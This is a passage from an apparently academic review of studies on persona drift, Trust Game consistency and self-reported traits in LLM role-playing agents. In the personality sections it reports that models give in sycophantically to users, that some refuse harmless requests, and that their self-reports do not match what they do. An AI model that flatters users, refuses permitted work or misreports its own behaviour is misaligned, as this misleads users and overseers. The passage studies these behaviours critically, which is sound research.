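In one run, agents with ruthless personas added nine more boundaries than they removed. This increase is weak evidence of moral improvement, because most of the new boundaries protected nobody. When the researchers set aside close paraphrases and counted only boundaries that protect others, the net gain was one.

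Fewer agents revised their profiles when the reflection threshold was higher. In runs of 40 steps, five of the 25 agents revised their profiles at a threshold of 40, two at 80, and one at 150. These figures are rough because each threshold was run only once, but the pattern is what we would expect from the design. A researcher could therefore make the nurse seem more or less changeable by adjusting a setting unrelated to her character.

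Ng and colleagues measured what agents wrote about themselves and did not test whether their actions also changed. They note that showing the model two versions of a profile may suggest that a change is expected. Deaths also distort the sample, since a dead agent can't revise its profile. In the three runs for which the paper reports survival by group, only 3 of 75 agents lived to the end.

### Reminders compared

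Repeating the persona is an obvious remedy if it fades as the transcript grows. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested when to repeat it and what to repeat. They had four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with moderate or strong symptoms of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns. After every four turns, the same four models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 54.

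Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so drift is still a large problem in recent models.

The researchers tried a two-sentence reminder to stay in character and a full repetition of the persona. They gave each either three times on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved more than about four points from its first value. In a fifth version, another model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote an instruction to correct the change, such as a request for a wandering reply if the student had become too attentive. The software removed every reminder after one reply.

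| Remedy | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period after the second rating, when reminders could first have an effect. The specific instruction reduced the rate of decline by 87% in that period, even though the score fell by almost eight points overall, because most of the fall came before the first instruction.

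Sending reminders only after drift appeared had no clear advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. It also used more reminders, because the score crossed the threshold so often that the typical conversation received four or five fixed-text reminders instead of three.

The reminders' effect faded quickly. When the full persona was repeated on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points between ratings if there was a reminder and fell by 5.2 points if there was none, although the second figure includes the steep drop at the start. The last scheduled reminder came just before the final rating, so the final scores probably overstate how well the fixed schedules worked.

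Repeating the persona on a schedule adds only a few paragraphs of text. The specific instruction requires four judges to rate the conversation every few turns and another model to write the correction. Leins and colleagues did not measure the total computation used.

The 87% figure also needs caution. The researchers used the same 18 symptoms to write the corrections and to measure their success, so the agent may have learned from the instructions to display whatever the questionnaire measures. They had no human ratings and no real students for comparison. A real student might describe the lost homework in the first few minutes and then talk about something else, so some of the decline may be realistic.

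### Drift towards the assistant

Attention decay might explain why a persona loses its influence, but not what replaces it. In several of these experiments, the replacement resembled the helpful assistant that post-training produces. For example, the student's symptoms faded. Abdulhai and colleagues report that models playing depressed patients tend to be "cured" after a few turns, and they suspect post-training made the models too cheerful for the role. Leins and colleagues similarly suggest that a learned tendency to give agreeable answers may pull agents away from difficult personas.

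If this is right, personas close to the assistant should drift less. Earlier work found almost no drift in students with mild or no symptoms, which is why Leins and colleagues left them out. But a symptom score that starts near zero cannot fall much, so we would expect this finding even if the explanation were wrong. A better test would be whether a persona more cheerful than the assistant becomes gloomier.

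### Training and scripting

Abdulhai and colleagues also tried to reduce drift by training the model itself with multi-turn reinforcement learning. The model produces whole conversations, the judge scores each line, and the training makes high-scoring lines more likely. The researchers trained Llama-8B this way, rewarding agreement with the persona. Compared with the untrained model, the score rose by 58.5% for the chat partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. The score stayed high in longer conversations, and the method did better than two other kinds of training. However, it requires access to the model's weights and a cluster of specialized processors.

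The training rewarded the same score that the researchers used to measure its success. They report that human ratings of the trained model's conversations supported the result, but *PICon* gives reason to doubt it. Under questioning, the trained agents contradicted themselves in only 4% of their answers, but they gave real answers to 20% of the questions, which resulted in an internal consistency score of 0.31. An agent that says little of relevance will rarely contradict its persona, so the reward may have encouraged evasion. *PICon* did not test the same model before training, however, so the model may already have been evasive.

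Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Persona*, leave the model unchanged and write a much longer prompt. They assume any behaviour the prompt doesn't specify will degrade over time, so an expert describes the character in a detailed interview, and the researchers turn the description into a three-layer script. The outer layer sets how the character talks. The middle layer contains beliefs and memories that come out only under certain conditions, and the inner layer contains motives the character must never state.

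In such a script, the nurse might speak in short, polite sentences and mention a bad investment only to someone she trusts. Her fear of depending on her children would affect what she says, but she would never talk about it. The script also divides the conversation into stages, such as guarded and cooperative, and lists the events that move her from one to the next.

Dror and colleagues tried this with two characters, both teenage girls, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One stayed in role over 49 turns, even when the user suddenly switched from Hebrew to English. The researchers did not measure drift or compare the script with a short persona, so the script's effect on drift is unknown. They report that the conversations were statistically indistinguishable from human ones, but so were 504 of 528 conversations with ordinary chatbots under the same test.

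The script takes an expert's time, and Dror and colleagues recommend it only for characters who mainly react to someone else. That restriction would exclude many members of a simulated society. A script could also make the society less informative, because the more it determines, the more a run will reproduce what the researchers wrote.

### Drift or a change of mind?

The nurse's remark about investing in her nephew's start-up could lower the first and third scores even if he had shown her two years of audited accounts before she invested. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalize justified changes, and training a model on such a score could teach it to avoid them. The specific instructions in the ADHD experiment have a similar problem. Even if the friend's advice had helped the student concentrate, the agent's next instruction might have been to get distracted again.

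A judge could instead read the conversation and decide whether anything in it gave the nurse a reason to change. But as the sealed monologues showed, a good reason that comes just before a change may not have caused it. Researchers could also decide in advance which events can change a character, as in the stages of *Deep Persona*. Each change is then easy to explain, but because the researchers wrote it themselves, they can't learn from it how people respond to evidence.

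Comparing conversations with and without good evidence would be more informative. Suppose again that the nurse distrusts a vaccine. Without reminders, she comes to accept it in 25% of conversations about the weather and in 60% of conversations in which a former colleague shows her good evidence, a difference of 35 percentage points. If reminders lower the two figures to 5% and 40%, the difference is still 35 points, so the reminders have reduced drift without making her harder to persuade. If they lower the figures to 5% and 10%, the difference is only 5 points, so they have also made her much harder to persuade.

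None of the drift experiments made this comparison, so it is unknown whether their remedies also suppress justified changes. The conformity results suggest they might, since Hussain and Nielbo's instruction to reflect also made models reject good corrections more often.

The risk probably depends on what the reminder contains. A reminder that describes the nurse but omits her view of the vaccine might keep her in character and still let her change her mind. Jang and colleagues' reminders, by contrast, restated the opinion.

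## Do agents act as they predict their characters will act?

The drift experiments compared what an agent said with its persona or with its earlier remarks. Tests of belief-behaviour consistency compare what an agent does with what the model predicted when not playing the role. Suppose a model predicts that retired people trust strangers more than students do. If its retired agents then trust strangers less than its student agents do, a researcher can't tell whether to treat the prediction or the agents' behaviour as the model's picture of retired people.

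In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) measured how consistently agents' actions matched their predictions in a game about money. They define a model's beliefs as whatever it predicts when asked. Predictions take only a few prompts, so the researchers hoped that checking them first would expose a model's mistaken assumptions before anyone paid for a large simulation. This check works only if the agents then act as predicted.

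### The Trust Game

Economists use the Trust Game to measure how much people trust a stranger. The first player, the trustor, receives $10 and chooses how much of it to send to the second player, the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee chooses how much to return. Economists treat the amount the trustor sends as the measure of trust. If our nurse sends $4, the trustee receives $12. If he returns $6, she ends up with $12, and if he returns nothing, she is left with $6.

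In the main experiment the agents played only the trustor, for a single round, so the other player's behaviour couldn't affect the results. The 50 personas came from an existing collection, GenAgents, and had attributes such as age, education, political views and work status. The researchers added randomly drawn Big Five traits. They ran the agents on three open-weight models from 2024: Google's Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B. In the prompt, they gave each agent its persona and the rules, told it to base its decision on the persona, and asked for its belief, desire and intention before the amount it would send.

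Mannekote and colleagues asked the model for predictions in three ways. First, they had it rank the values of one attribute, such as the age groups 18–29, 30–44, 45–64 and 65+, by how trusting people in each group are, without mentioning the game. Second, they asked the same question but included the rules of the game. Third, they gave the model the rules and had it imagine an experiment with 100 people per group, then estimate how many dollars each group would send on average and how widely the amounts would vary.

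### Comparing predictions with play

The researchers compared the predicted order of the groups with the order of the average amounts that the agents sent, using rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of groups and d is the difference between a group's predicted and actual rank. Here is an invented example in which the model gets two neighbouring age groups the wrong way round.

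| Age group | Predicted rank | Average sent | Actual rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65+ | 1 | $6.80 | 1 | 0 |
| 45–64 | 2 | $5.90 | 3 | 1 |
| 30–44 | 3 | $6.10 | 2 | 1 |
| 18–29 | 4 | $5.00 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The same mistake lowers ρ more when an attribute has fewer values. Swapping two neighbours gives a ρ of 0.5 with three groups and −1 with two.

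Because rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, the second measure uses eta-squared (η²), the share of the variation in the amounts that lies between groups:

η² = variation between group averages / total variation

Variation here means a sum of squared distances from an average. In a sample reply in the paper, the model estimates that extremely liberal people would send $6.50, slightly liberal people $5.50, slightly conservative people $4.50 and extremely conservative people $3.50. With 100 people per group and an overall average of $5, the variation between groups is 100 × (1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5²) = 500. The model also estimated the spread within each group, which adds about 1,641 to the total. It therefore predicts that political views account for 23% of the variation (η² = 500/2,141 ≈ 0.23). The gap is the absolute difference between this figure and the one the researchers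 found in actual play, so a gap of 0 means that the attribute mattered exactly as much as the model had predicted.

### How well the predictions matched

The table gives the median rank correlation over nine attributes, with the median gap in eta-squared in brackets.

| What the model predicted | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, without the rules | 0.80 (0.02) | 0.49 (0.01) | 0.80 (0.09) |
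| Trust, with the rules | 0.40 (0.06) | 0.50 (0.01) | 0.40 (0.09) |
| Dollars, with the rules | 0.83 (0.10) | 0.50 (0.03) | 0.00 (0.21) |

Telling the model about the game did not make its predictions match its play better. The median hardly moved for Llama 70B and fell from 0.80 to 0.40 for the other two. That fall exaggerates the change, because the median of nine values is the fifth-highest, and a change in one value can move it a lot. For Llama 8B, it halved because the prediction for one attribute, work status, matched the play less well than before.

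Mannekote and colleagues also conclude that asking for dollars gives more accurate rankings than asking about trust, but their results barely support this. Dollar predictions beat the question without the rules by only 0.03 for Gemma and 0.01 for Llama 70B. For Llama 8B, dollar predictions did worst, with a median of 0.00.

Dollar predictions exaggerated how much attributes matter. The gap was largest for openness (0.54 to 0.56, depending on the model) and conscientiousness (0.40 to 0.49). The wording of the question probably accounts for part of this, because the model had to imagine an experiment that controls for other factors. The 50 agents differed in age, politics, education and other attributes all at once, and those differences add to the total variation. Even if openness affected the agents exactly as predicted, it would account for a smaller share of the variation when the agents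 played than in the imagined experiment.

The small gaps for the other two methods aren't very informative either. If an attribute had no influence, eta-squared would still average about 0.06 for 50 agents divided into four groups, and about 0.10 for six groups. In another sample reply, the model estimates the effect of political views on trust at 0.10, and a guess that small will be close to almost any weak effect.

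The prediction in the same reply contradicts itself, which raises a more basic doubt about what the researchers elicited. The reply ranks the extremely liberal as the most trusting group, but then explains the size of the effect using an order that starts with the extremely conservative.

### What 50 agents can show

Four of the nine attributes have only two or three values, so a good score is easy to get by chance. A random guess about US citizenship, for example, has a 50% chance of scoring a perfect 1. If all the predictions were random, the median over the nine attributes would reach 0.5 about one time in eight, so Llama 70B's results are hard to distinguish from guessing. The median would reach 0.8 less than one time in a hundred, so the best results for Gemma and Llama 8B probably reflect some real agreement.

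Some attributes were much more predictable than others. For openness, all three models predicted the order perfectly under all three ways of asking. For education, all nine correlations were negative. Personality may be easier to predict from because the persona describes it with a word that bears on the decision, whereas a degree is only indirect evidence of how someone treats strangers. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

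A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the agents acted against the model's predictions. With 50 personas and four age groups, each group has about a dozen members. If the group over 65 happened to include many agents low in openness, it might send less than the model had predicted for that age, even if the model applied its assumptions about both age and openness perfectly. Researchers could avoid this by varying only a persona's age, for example by comparing the nurse at 68 with the same nurse at 40.

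The researchers also raised the starting sum from $10 to $44 and $100, and reported that consistency stayed fairly stable for most models. Their figures show this only for Llama 70B. Gemma's average rank correlation fell from 0.50 to −0.14, and Llama 8B's rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9. The caption calls these correlations with human behaviour, so it's unclear what they measure.

### Putting beliefs into the prompt

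If agents don't act on the model's predictions, a researcher might try writing those predictions into the agents' prompts, which Mannekote and colleagues call self-conditioning. They turned the model's rankings into plain sentences, such as "people aged 30–44 are more trusting than people aged 45–64", and gave every agent the whole list. They then repeated this with altered rankings to test whether a researcher could override the model's predictions about people.

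The slightly altered rankings had a correlation of 0.8 with the originals, and the strongly altered ones 0.2. These figures must be approximate for some attributes, because no ranking of two or three groups has exactly those correlations. The scores below compare the agents' behaviour with whichever ranking was in the prompt. The two rows marked "if ignored" are rough estimates, not taken from the paper, of how a model would score if its agents ignored the ranking.

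| Ranking in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with the model's own) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Slightly altered, if ignored | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Strongly altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Strongly altered, if ignored | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Self-conditioning brought both Llama models closer to their own predictions, though this may have little to do with belief. Jang and colleagues' debaters also stuck to a position when a line in the prompt restated it, even if it had never been theirs. In strategic games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) likewise found that models' choices were more sensitive to beliefs written into the prompt than to beliefs read from their internal activity. Neither kind of belief consistently raised the models'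 expected winnings more than the other.

Gemma's score fell to about zero. The paper calls the model unresponsive, but if Gemma had ignored the list, it would have scored about 0.40 again. Either the list changed its agents' behaviour in some other direction or the score varies a lot from run to run.

Each altered ranking is also a new standard for judging the agents, so their scores can fall even if their behaviour stays the same. The scores therefore don't establish Mannekote and colleagues' conclusion that imposed beliefs undermine consistency. For the four age groups, the agents' behaviour has a correlation of 0.8 with the model's own ranking. Swapping two neighbours in that ranking can produce three altered rankings. If the agents ignore the change and send exactly what they sent before, their behaviour will have a correlation of 1 with one altered ranking and 0.4 with each of the other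 two, so the average falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

The estimates in the table extend this reasoning by multiplying a model's score without a list by the correlation between the two rankings. Llama 70B's scores are close to the estimates. With strongly altered rankings, all three models scored higher than they would have if they had ignored the list. Only Gemma and Llama 8B scored clearly below the estimates, both with slightly altered rankings. Llama 8B scored 1.00 with its own ranking, −0.14 after a slight change and 0.40 after a large one, which looks more like noise than a response to the size of the change.

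A model that followed an imposed ranking perfectly would have scored 1, and none came close. So the experiment shows that a researcher couldn't rely on a list of sentences to change how these models portray people. To find out whether the list also made the agents less faithful to the model's original predictions, the researchers would have to compare the same behaviour with both rankings.

### Forecasting one character over six rounds

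In a second experiment, the models forecast what a single character, rather than a group, would send in each of six rounds. The character received a fresh $10 every round, and the partner followed a fixed rule of returning at most $1, $3 or $5, however much the partner had received. Mannekote and colleagues measured how far the forecasts were, on average, from the amounts sent. If a model forecasts that the nurse will send $5 every round and she sends $5, $5, $4, $3, $2 and $2, the errors are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3 dollars, an average of $1.50.

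For most combinations of model and partner, forecasts further ahead had larger errors. The exception was Llama 8B with the two more generous partners, where the error stayed level or fell slightly.

The paper's sample forecasts look odd even without comparing them to how the agents played. One is for a 25-year-old man from Arkansas whose partner returns up to $5. Every round is the same, and a player who only wants money should always send $2, because it triples to $6 and $5 comes back. In the forecast, he sends nothing in the first round, $3 in the second and third, and nothing after that. The reason given for stopping in the fourth round is that he hasn't received any money yet, which contradicts the sentence just before it, where his partner has consistently returned $5.

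The error may grow simply because the forecasting model and the playing agent have different information. In the published prompt templates, the forecasting model gets a description of the partner's rule but no record of earlier rounds, while the playing agent gets the record and must work out the rule. If the nurse sends $8 in the first round and gets $1 back, every later decision will depend on an event that the forecast did not include. People can't fully foresee such events either, and the experiment had no human forecasters for comparison.

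The cause hardly matters for Mannekote and colleagues' purpose. A researcher who wants to know how 50 agents will play one round can run the round for little more than it costs to ask for predictions. Advance warning would save the most money in long simulations, where the predictions were least accurate.

### Newer models

The three models are at least two generations out of date. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, might apply their predictions more consistently. The closest evidence comes from two studies without personas, in which researchers asked models about facts and then gave them decisions that depended on those facts.

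Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition, and in a separate conversation asked them what to do about the patient. The decision and the stated probability together predicted whether the patient had the condition better than the probability alone did, so the decisions drew on information that the stated probabilities left out. The difference was small for the strongest models.

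*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden villain in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, the researchers asked nine models the same 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions. They then tested whether a single hidden number, read as the model's degree of belief, could connect its answers.

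For the most capable models, the researchers could use one set of answers to predict the other, putting 80% to 95% of pairs in the right order, where chance would give 50%. A single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. These models also treated equivalent decisions differently, and often needed more confidence to act if the researchers described the action as a bet. That effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

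This makes it likely that some of the inconsistency in the Trust Game came from weak models and would shrink with better ones. Smolin and Wilder's test differs from the Trust Game, though, because their models gave a probability and made a decision without playing a character, on questions with a right answer. A model that predicts what a retired nurse would do and then plays her has to keep two descriptions of an invented person consistent, and nothing outside the text determines which is correct.

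More reasoning won't necessarily make answers from separate conversations agree either. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case and asked for probabilities after each. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning came before. If the nurse's prediction follows one line of reasoning and her play follows another, they may disagree even if each fits its own reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a study of poker-playing agents, checks separately whether an agent carries out the decision it states and whether that decision follows from its reasoning. It locates the failure between the reasoning and the decision, which suggests that a single reply may also be inconsistent.

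A persona can strongly affect how an agent acts when it states the relevant disposition outright. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave 800 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B personas that expressed an attitude to risk and an intention to seek or avoid it. The agents then foraged for rewards at nine locations, numbered from 1 (safest) to 9 (most dangerous). Risk-averse agents chose location 3.1 on average, neutral agents 4.5 and risk-seeking agents 7.2. In the Trust Game, by contrast, most attributes only implied how a character would treat a stranger. An agent may therefore be more likely to act on "careful with her money" than on "aged 68", although the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

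An agent's answers to a questionnaire may not predict how it will play. In *Social Priors* (2026), models trained to be antisocial had lower trust scores on a questionnaire than the original model, but they sent more money to partners they had no record of.

### Do agents play the game as people do?

Even agents that act as predicted may play differently from people. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared agents with human players in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, the source of the belief, desire and intention format. They had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background, and ran them on GPT-4 and a range of older or smaller models.

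People in the human experiments sent $5.97 on average. Most GPT-4 agents sent more, with an average of $6.90. Players may send money in the Trust Game out of generosity as well as trust. To separate the two, Xie and colleagues used the Dictator Game, in which the second player can't return anything. People sent $6.00 in the Trust Game and $3.60 in the Dictator Game, so they sent $2.40 more when they could get something back. GPT-4 agents sent $6.90 and $6.30, a difference of only $0.60.

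The researchers count this as human-like because both differences point the same way, but the sizes of the differences suggest otherwise. About 40% of what people sent depended on the hope of getting something back, compared with about 9% for GPT-4. If our nurse ran on GPT-4, she would probably send most of her $6 or $7 to someone who could never repay her, and a researcher who looked only at the Trust Game would mistake her generosity for trust.

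Agents behaved more like people in other comparisons. People were more willing to take a risk on another person than on a lottery with the same odds (54% versus 29%), and GPT-4 agents showed the same preference more strongly (72% versus 21%). Over several rounds, human players mostly returned more than their partner had sent, kept the ratio between the two fairly steady and avoided sudden jumps. Of 16 pairs of GPT-4 agents, 88%, 88% and 100% showed these patterns, respectively. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 63%, 56% and 44%.

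Xie and colleagues also read the agents' stated beliefs, desires and intentions, and found that they fit the amounts sent. An agent that expressed faith in humanity sent $10, and one that mentioned knowing nothing about the other player sent $5. This is weaker evidence than Mannekote and colleagues' test. The agent writes its reasons and then the amount in one reply, so the reasons are in the context window and can influence the amount, whereas a prediction made in a separate conversation cannot.

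*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that language models and people began with similar levels of trust but differed in how much they returned as trustees. In a single round, people returned 17% and the models between 23% and 32%. In a repeated game, people returned 34%, ChatGPT-4 51%, and Bard and Claude 17% to 21%.

Progress in general ability hasn't clearly fixed this. *BehaviorBench* (2026) measures how far the distribution of a model's choices is from the human one, with lower scores for a closer match. In the trustor's role, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 30.8, further from human play than the much older Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 21.3. GLM-5.2 scored 20.3.

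Agents can closely match people's average behaviour but arrive at it differently. Okada and colleagues paired their foraging agents and compared them with 764 people who had done the same task. In both groups, cautious and bold partners moved towards each other's choices. People moved more when they were further from their partner, and they also responded to the partner's last move. The agents responded only weakly to the distance, and the researchers detected no response to the partner's last move.

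## Do the personality traits an agent reports predict its behaviour?

Researchers can use a questionnaire to quickly check a role-playing agent before a simulation. If the agent that plays our nurse agrees that she plans ahead and avoids risks, they may conclude that the persona is working. That conclusion is justified only if agents that give cautious answers also act cautiously.

Most research on this question tests a model's default character, meaning how it answers and acts when nobody has assigned it a persona. These tests show whether a model's self-reports help predict its behaviour. They are only indirect evidence about simulated people, because assigning a persona might make a model's actions match its answers more or less closely. Three of the studies below also tested assigned personas.

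### Two questionnaires and four tasks

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 post-trained models two questionnaires designed for people. One measures the Big Five personality traits and the other self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and keep to goals. The models ranged from small open-weight ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in this part of the study they all answered in their default character.

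The researchers then adapted four tasks from psychology. To measure risk-taking, they used a card game in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some will earn points and others will lose them. For social bias, they had the model match names typical of different groups with positive or negative words. For honesty, they asked factual questions and compared the model's initial confidence in its answers with its accuracy, and then with its confidence when it reviewed the same answers. For sycophancy, the tendency to adopt someone else's opinion, they gave the model a moral dilemma, presented it again with a user's opposing view, and recorded whether the model changed its answer.

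Research on people suggests which direction the link between a trait and a task should run for most pairs. For example, agreeable people should be more sycophantic, and people with good self-regulation should take fewer risks. In the models, about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, well above the roughly 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction expected from research on people, close to the 50% expected by chance. The models' self-reported traits were somewhat related to their behaviour, but a researcher could not have used human psychology to predict the direction of the links.

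In the largest Qwen model, links between reported traits and behaviour ran in the same direction as in humans 82% of the time. It was the only model clearly above chance. The figure was 68% for GPT-4o, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 43% to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Size alone doesn't explain the result, because Llama 3.1 405B is larger and did not stand out. The result might be luck, since there is about a one in four chance that at least one of 12 models would stand out by accident.

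The scores for individual models also measure something different from the human studies, which compare one person with another. Each model went through the questionnaires and tasks 27 times, with different prompts, temperatures and runs. Its score depends on whether, for example, it was more sycophantic under the settings that made its questionnaire answers more agreeable.

Post-training makes it harder to test whether a model's behaviour varies with the traits it reports. Han and colleagues gave the questionnaires to six small models before and after post-training, and found that the later versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Their answers also varied less from run to run on five of the six scales. If a model's answers barely change, there is little variation to compare with its behaviour.

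### Broad traits and specific intentions

Personality traits are weak predictors of single acts in people too. Some of the same researchers took up this objection in a second study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), citing evidence that the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so a trait rarely accounts for more than 4% of the differences in what people do on one occasion. The nurse may be conscientious and still forget her niece's birthday. A person's stated intention to do a specific thing is a much better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.47, or 22% of the variation.

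The objection explains why the links in the first study might be weak, but not why half of the significant ones had the wrong sign. Even if the true correlation between a model's answers and actions were only 0.20, the measured correlation would be positive in roughly four out of five sets of 27 runs.

To give the models a fairer test, Kocielnik and colleagues used the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. The theory holds that people's intentions are the most direct predictor of their actions. An intention depends on a person's attitude to the act, what she thinks others expect of her (the subjective norm) and whether she believes she can do it (perceived behavioural control). Questionnaires based on the theory specify the action, its target, the context and the time. A researcher would ask the nurse whether she intends to turn down the start-up shares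 when the adviser rings on Friday, rather than whether she sees herself as cautious.

The researchers tested 11 models on the same four kinds of task. For each task, they wrote two questionnaires, each about a different policy, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game. A model rated one of the policies and then did the task in the same conversation, without being told to behave consistently. The researchers scored how well its behaviour fitted the policy in the questionnaire, so a model scored well if it approved of avoiding losses and then turned over few cards.

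In the main experiment the models again played no assigned character. Over the three tasks other than bias, the average correlation was 0.40, close to the human figure for intentions. Big Five questionnaires in the same setting predicted almost nothing. The best trait for each of those tasks reached a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were significant, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

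| Task | Correlation in one conversation | Correlation across separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The figures for the first three tasks are somewhat inflated, because they come from whichever part of the questionnaire best matched behaviour in each task. The paper is also unclear about which part should have matched best, linking honesty to attitude in one place and to perceived control in another. But the Big Five results were selected in the same way and still failed to predict behaviour, so asking about the specific behaviour does seem to help.

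Models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid social bias made more stereotyped pairings. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. They count the result as support for the theory. Even so, a researcher who took these models' answers at face value would have expected fewer stereotyped pairings.

### Why agreement in one conversation may be priming

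When a model answers a questionnaire and then acts in the same conversation, the questionnaire is still in its context window. The text describes a way of behaving, such as judging independently, and may influence the model's behaviour as an instruction would, an effect called priming. A model that tends to endorse whatever policy it reads will also rate that policy highly. The rating and the behaviour then agree because the same text influenced both, so their agreement is no evidence of how the model behaves without it.

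Kocielnik and colleagues gave models the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations with the same settings, much as a person might fill in a questionnaire and act a week later without it in front of her. If a stable disposition produced both the answer and the act, separating them should make little difference.

For sycophancy, testing behaviour in a fresh conversation instead of after the questionnaire lowered the correlation between self-report and behaviour from 0.47 to about zero. The models' self-reports changed little between the two arrangements, with a correlation of 0.59. Their behaviour had a correlation of −0.02, so how a model acted after the questionnaire did not predict how it acted without it. Some models almost never gave in to the user after answering the questionnaire but did so 75% to 100% of the time in a fresh conversation. A safety test that put the questionnaire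 and the behaviour test in one conversation would have greatly underestimated how often these models give in.

Honesty kept most of its correlation, which suggests that something in the model shapes both its answers and its behaviour. The researchers call this result provisional because they couldn't run one of their usual checks and because the two honesty policies (matching confidence to accuracy and keeping confidence steady) are not opposites.

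Only two of the 11 models stayed coherent across conversations when the researchers pooled the tasks: Claude Haiku 4.5, which fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B, which rose from 0.38 to 0.66. The large Qwen model, the exception in the first study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The two studies used different instruments, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it gives little reason to think this model's self-reports are unusually reliable.

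Interviewing a simulated agent can therefore change how it later behaves. If the software keeps the nurse's answers in her memory stream, it may later retrieve them and put them in the prompt. She would then be more likely to act as she said, much as Jang and colleagues' debaters kept to a position that the prompt restated. Her answers would be part of her instructions, so a researcher could no longer use them as an independent measurement.

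### Questions written for language models

Both studies used questionnaires from human psychology, which may miss the ways in which models differ, such as how often they add unnecessary disclaimers. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits that do vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests. The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every question 30 times in their default character.

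Contreras looked for groups of questions that models tended to answer in similar ways and found five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire did well on the usual internal checks. The same five traits emerged from each half of the data, and questions about the same trait gave consistent results.

To measure behaviour, Contreras had each model answer 20 ordinary user requests five times. Three language models rated all the replies on the five traits, and 151 people rated a sample. This design compares models with one another, as human studies compare people. It also rates each model on many replies, so any failure of traits to predict behaviour is harder to excuse on the usual grounds that traits predict single acts poorly.

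The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09. With only 25 models, a single correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance, but the average over five traits is more precise, and its 95% confidence interval had an upper limit of 0.18. The human ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the language models' ratings, so they were not just noise.

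Self-reports failed most clearly for guardedness. People rated this trait more reliably than any other, yet models' self-reported guardedness had a correlation of −0.14 with people's ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but even that could be chance, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

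The form of the question also mattered. When Contreras asked about the same habits through short scenarios with four options, the models' ranking was unrelated to the earlier one. This makes it hard to say what a model's self-reported level of guardedness is, even before comparing it with behaviour.

Kocielnik and colleagues are more optimistic about comparisons between models. They report that differences in self-reports between models went with differences in behaviour, and suggest that questionnaires could help in choosing a model. They tested 11 models, fewer than half as many as Contreras.

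Contreras also found that self-reports can look more accurate when the judges are language models than when they are people. On responsiveness, self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with the language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who relied on the language models' ratings alone would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04) and Contreras did not correct for the number of comparisons, so the comparison needs repeating.

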